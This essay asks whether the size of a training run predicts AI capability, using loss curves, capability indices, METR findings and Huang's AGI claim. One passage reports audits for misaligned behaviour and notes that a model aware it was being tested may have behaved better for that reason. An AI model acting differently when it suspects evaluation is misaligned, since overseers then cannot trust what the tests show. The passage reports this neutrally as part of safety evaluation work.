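DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Its later model Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on nearly five times as many tokens. The DeepMind formula gives Gopher a reducible loss of 0.303 and Chinchilla 0.247. Doubling both Gopher's parameters and its training tokens, which takes four times the compute, would have given 0.248. Dividing the compute better therefore reduced the loss almost as much as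 a cluster four times as large would have.

Other gains come from cleaner training text, better optimisers and designs such as the mixture of experts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for planning training runs was threefold a year, with sixfold at the top of its range. The paper's estimate is based on benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements after pretraining, so the rate for loss alone may be lower.

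The table shows how many GPUs a later run of the same length would need to match a run on 100,000 GPUs today.

| Delay | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58,000 GPUs | 41,000 GPUs |
| 1 year | 33,000 GPUs | 17,000 GPUs |
| 2 years | 11,000 GPUs | 2,800 GPUs |

Over five months, roughly the time between GPT-5.5 and Astra, progress in methods at these rates is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.6 or 2.1. The additional GPUs multiplied compute by 1.33. Better methods would therefore have lowered Astra's loss more than the larger cluster did, unless OpenAI's progress was unusually slow in those months.

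OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which seems to contradict such estimates. If efficiency had tripled every year, it would have grown about 20-fold over that period, and with constant compute the reducible loss would have fallen by 37%. If the floor is 0.5, the loss would have dropped from 0.91 to 0.76, about the level of GPT-6.2 Astra.

This may be partly because a developer can use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of lowering its loss. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI did this at least once. Some of the progress was in RL, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. If research accumulated without going into a large pretraining run, as gw suggests, years of progress would show up in the loss all at once. In that case, better methods could account for most of the fall in loss, even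 though it happened just as the clusters grew.

Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of Anthropic's capability gains in recent years. He considers pretraining loss a much better indicator of a model's real capability than total training compute, 机器之心 reports. Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much larger, according to IT之家. Both speak for Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their account may apply less well to OpenAI.

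### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. The table gives the values reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
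| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell more evenly than OpenAI's. From June 2024 to April 2026, it fell by about 0.016 a year. The released models have improved faster since then, but how much faster depends on the date of Fable 5.2. 机器之心 dates it to September, which gives about 0.031 a year, twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI puts its release on 9 November, which gives about 0.022. If the unreleased models are included, with the November one as the end point, the rate since April is 0.043 a year. That is a clear acceleration, but smaller than the one METR found for OpenAI.

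Opus 5.5 is good evidence that methods are improving. It has a lower loss than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier and belongs to a line of larger models. Anthropic could have made up for Opus 5.5's smaller size by training it on more text, so the comparison doesn't prove that it took less compute. Still, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP, so the company kept lowering loss without every release needing a training run as large as 100,000 Blackwell GPUs make possible.

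### Why the two curves can't be compared directly

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it predicts better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761.

A difference in units alone can produce a gap of that size. In the tokeniser example above, the total error was 27, or 0.90 or 1.00 per token depending on the tokeniser. If the code is 100 bytes long, the error is 0.27 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on how a tokeniser splits it. In this example, that would be 0.39 bits per byte (0.27 divided by ln 2).

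Reporting loss in bits per byte would not remove the differences between test sets. The lowest achievable loss is lower for repetitive code than for varied prose, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Microsoft avoided the difference in text by testing MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokeniser. That makes its loss of 0.819 the most directly comparable figure from another developer. OpenAI's models could still have an advantage if they had trained on other parts of OpenAI's code.

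Choices in training can also change the loss without making the finished model much better or worse. 机器之心 lists examples from Kaplan, including how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, whether the model also trains towards a second objective, and whether the test data are in a familiar format. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be highly capable but would have an infinite loss, because the error for a token with probability zero is infinite.

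Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the leading developers. The test set would have to stay secret, since any company that trained on it would lower its loss without improving its model.

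## What the size of a run shows about capability

Jensen Huang's post about GPT-6 Astra, which Revell (2026) covered in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, went from a GPU count to the arrival of AGI in three sentences. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but people usually mean AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning is:

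1. The training run used more GPUs than earlier runs.
2. So it used more training compute.
3. So the pretrained model predicts text better, which means it has a lower loss.
4. So the finished model is more capable.
5. So it has reached a named threshold, such as AGI.

The first four steps are plausible if nothing else changes from one model to the next. But developers also change the length of the run, the training methods and the amount of RL, any of which can matter more than the number of GPUs.

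### From GPUs to loss

Training on more GPUs takes more compute unless the developer shortens the run enough to offset the increase. A run on 75,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 6.75 million GPU-days, while one on 100,000 GPUs for 60 days uses 6 million. But companies build larger clusters mostly to use more compute, and Astra very probably took more than OpenAI's models from 2025 or earlier. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain, because OpenAI trained that model only months before, perhaps on 75,000 GPUs.

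More compute reliably lowers loss when a developer keeps its methods fixed. It is a much less reliable guide to how models from different developers compare, as xAI's Grok 4 suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Grok 4's loss is not public, so it is also possible that the pretrained model was excellent but xAI's post-training was less effective than its rivals'.

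As of September 2025, the largest training runs were not generally producing the best models. Epoch AI found that month that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used for the very largest models was growing fivefold a year, which would multiply it by about 56 over the two and a half years since GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

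Grok 4 and Behemoth would very likely have been worse with less compute. Scaling laws predict only that, so a GPU count is informative mainly when compared with the same developer's other runs.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The inference from loss to capability has the best public evidence against it. Most of that evidence comes from Kaplan's December article, which compares the pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on a capability index.

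The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called AECI. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, both use item response theory, a method that can put people who took different exams on a common scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

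A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should get 50%. If *s*(*C* − *D*) is 1, it should get 73%, and if it is 2, 88%. Software fits *C*, *D* and *s* to all the known results, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the benchmarks. A ten-point gap at the bottom of the scale may not mean the same practical difference as a ten-point gap at the top.

AECI adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores are not interchangeable with those Epoch AI publishes. The table combines the losses with the AECI scores that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. Losses are comparable only within each company.

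| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The o3 model scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the difference in their loss could easily be measurement error. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale RL, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Claude Sonnet similarly gained 10.5 points over three versions with almost no change in loss.

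GPT-4.5 is a stronger counterexample, because its loss is clearly lower than o3's but it scores 12 points less. A rule that set a minimum loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

The same figures also give some evidence that scale helps. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both date from before OpenAI applied reasoning RL to all its main models, and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 is larger, has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher. The models came out nine months apart, so other improvements probably contributed, but the higher score is what we would expect if a better pretrained model is more capable when the later training is similar.

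### Loss and capability in the 2026 Claude models

Anthropic's more recent models fit the simple view better. The table pairs their losses with their AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
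| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and a 0.01 lower loss goes with a score about 5.6 points higher. The August model and Opus 5.5 are the only neighbouring pair that breaks this pattern, because the August model has both a lower loss and a lower score.

This strong correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because all seven models come from one company. Anthropic was improving its RL during the same months, so the loss and the score would both tend to improve with time even if neither affected the other. Similar gains in score also came with very different drops in loss. The score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 as the loss fell by 0.002, and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 as the loss fell by 0.011.

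A better test would compare models of different sizes that had the same training after pretraining. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come close, because Anthropic post-trained them in the same batch, together with the smaller Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fable's loss is 0.006 lower and its score is 2 points higher. That advantage is real but small compared with the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it used to train either model, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute those 2 points required.

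Larger pretrained models may also have benefits that the index doesn't measure. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the four models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

### The case for pretraining

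OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for a closer connection between loss and capability. In his account, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw them out. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which encouraged OpenAI to develop the training that led to reasoning models. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once loss fell below 0.8.

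This is a good answer to the equal-loss comparisons. The RL that turned a model like GPT-4o into one like o1 needed a pretrained model that could already reason a little. It would presumably have achieved very little with GPT-2, which could barely write coherent paragraphs. In Pachocki's view, o1 and o3 show how much untapped ability a pretrained model of that quality had, and a better one should have more.

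The most striking evidence cited for a link between lower loss and capability comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doesn't dispute this but questions whether the lower loss was the cause, since everything about the models was improving at once. OpenAI could test this by applying its newest RL to an older pretrained model and giving that model the same problems, but it has not published such an experiment.

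Pachocki also says no one could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. Loss may therefore be a useful warning that new abilities are coming, but it can't be used to work out what a particular model can do.

Trends suggest that RL was the larger influence until 2026. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus on RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat in that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

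Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, according to 机器之心, points out that when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, its ECI scores did not speed up to the same degree. This fits poorly with Pachocki's suggestion that small reductions in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence as the loss nears its floor, because capability should then have accelerated more than loss did. But ECI scores were already rising quickly because of RL while loss was flat, so a revival of pretraining would add to that growth without multiplying it by seven.

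### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely taken less compute to train. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before.

Epoch AI attributes this to the low cost of RL at the time. Post-training cost about a hundredth as much as pretraining, and from about September 2024, tripling spending on post-training helped at least as much as tripling spending on pretraining. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute,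 which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. RL needs many experiments, each of which takes longer and costs more with a larger model. It also needs good tasks and data, which take time to make. And OpenAI was under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

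A shortage of GPUs explains all this at least as well as the view, held by many commentators, that scaling had stopped working. A GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. According to an estimate by You, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. GPT-5 is good evidence that a developer can get a better model from less training compute, but not that the same methods would have failed to produce a still better one with more.

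The total for final runs also leaves out what OpenAI spent on research. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion. It also thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments were included.

### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In the same analysis, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The advantage of scaling RL was temporary, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it greatly increases the total. OpenAI was also about to get many more GPUs, including those at Abilene. Epoch AI added that a lack of good pretraining data or RL tasks could delay the return to larger runs.

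The forecast was very probably right, though only a compute figure from OpenAI could settle the matter. OpenAI calls Astra's run its largest. If GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it took roughly 10^26 FLOP. That tenfold increase would be half of one of OpenAI's old hundredfold steps on a logarithmic scale. At the speed NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3, Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would pass 10^26 FLOP in 13 days.

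The Transformer article made a bolder forecast, that no new run would reach 10^27 FLOP of pretraining until 2027. Astra may not have disproved it. At the same measured speed, the cluster would need 130 days to reach 10^27, close to the most that the construction schedule in Abilene allowed. A faster number format could have made 10^27 feasible.

Epoch AI forecast how much compute would go into GPT-6. The forecast's success isn't evidence that compute was the main reason for Astra's abilities, since OpenAI also spent the year between GPT-5 and Astra improving its methods.

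### Astra and Claude Fable

OpenAI's largest run produced GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on Epoch AI's public index and was the leading model for about two months. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 174. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable.

On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 179.4 to 176.4, and even Opus 5.5, from a smaller line of models, leads Astra by a point. These leads are too small to trust because, as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public configuration.

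Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute Fable 5.2 took to train, or how many chips it used and of which kind. The company says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Fable 5.2 may be an exception. It could have matched Astra with a fraction of the compute, or its run could have been just as large. The two models also differ in training data, RL and release date, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale.

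A model with a high score isn't necessarily the most useful one. In *AI #197* (thezvi), Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and he kept working mostly with Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it illustrates how much depends on training choices that have little to do with the size of the pretraining run.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

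Outsiders seldom have the data to separate the effect of compute from the effects of other factors. But METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people and saw internal figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores.

METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage of the report quoted by thezvi, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the current acceleration, but was much less certain of this.

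METR's result rules out bigger training runs as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to its models' abilities. Compute can contribute a great deal to progress without contributing to a change in its rate. Suppose that growth in training compute adds 6 points a year both before and after the acceleration, while total progress rises from 14 points a year to 27. Compute then accounts for 6 of the 27 points but none of the 13-point increase.

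The estimated acceleration is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

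*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. It points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did not. Large-scale RL could explain both that speed-up and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, AI assistance in research would explain less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks. Training compute as a whole would still not explain it, provided METR read the internal figures correctly.

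### What the other GPUs do

The strongest argument for the importance of compute concerns the GPUs outside the final run. Researchers need them to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour without adding compute makes progress 46% faster, since 2^0.55 is 1.46. Doubling both labour and compute makes progress twice as fast. A company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't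 depend on this equation.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because the compute used for experiments is separate from the compute used to train a finished model. That distinction also explains how Kaplan can consider total training compute a poor measure of capability and still call compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. METR saw no sign that a lack of compute for either purpose would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months, though it was not confident of this.

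An announcement of a record training run can thus be good evidence that a company has a large fleet, and a large fleet helps it improve its methods. This connection between GPUs and capability is less direct than the one the five-step argument assumes, and it would hold even if the company's best model came from one of its smaller runs.

### Has AGI arrived?

Huang followed his GPU count with the line "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" and then announced AGI. But o1 is poor support for the argument that larger runs produce more capable models, because it has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and its higher score comes from training done after pretraining.

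Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that an "AGI era" was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, the model before it or the one after it, according to ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*. His claim is more cautious than Huang's. It also doesn't depend on the size of Astra's run, since he accepted that the era could have started with the previous model and had said that no earlier OpenAI run used more than 100,000 GPUs.

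Both men gain if people believe them. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports that NVIDIA's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion in August, more than double that of a year before, with $89 billion coming from data centres. Huang ended his post by mentioning the 400,000 GPUs due to come online next. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and it needs investors and suppliers, including NVIDIA, to keep financing its expansion.

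Huang's interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but his record gives further reason for caution. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was the second time in 2026 he had declared AGI's arrival, and that he based the first declaration on the popularity of AI agents. Wide use and a large training run share no standard that a model could pass or fail. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

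The dispute depends mostly on how AGI is defined. TechRadar describes it as a system that can beat humans at any task involving thought. UNIAN, citing Business Insider, gives the usual meaning as thinking, learning and solving intellectual problems independently at a human level or above. A model could meet this second, weaker standard years before the first. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang and Brockman had given neither a clear definition nor convincing evidence that Astra meets it.

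Serious evidence supports Brockman. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment and then plan how to succeed. OpenAI's models have also solved open problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve. Any case for AGI has to rest on results like these, which would be just as impressive if OpenAI had trained the model on a tenth as many GPUs.

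Performance in ordinary work is harder to measure, and the evidence there is less favourable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It looks at the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success. Inside OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, or by extrapolations from METR's benchmark. Growth slower than those forecasts can still be fast. But real work is messier than tasks a computer can grade, and a definition of AGI that requires human-level performance across all intellectual work has to include that messier work.
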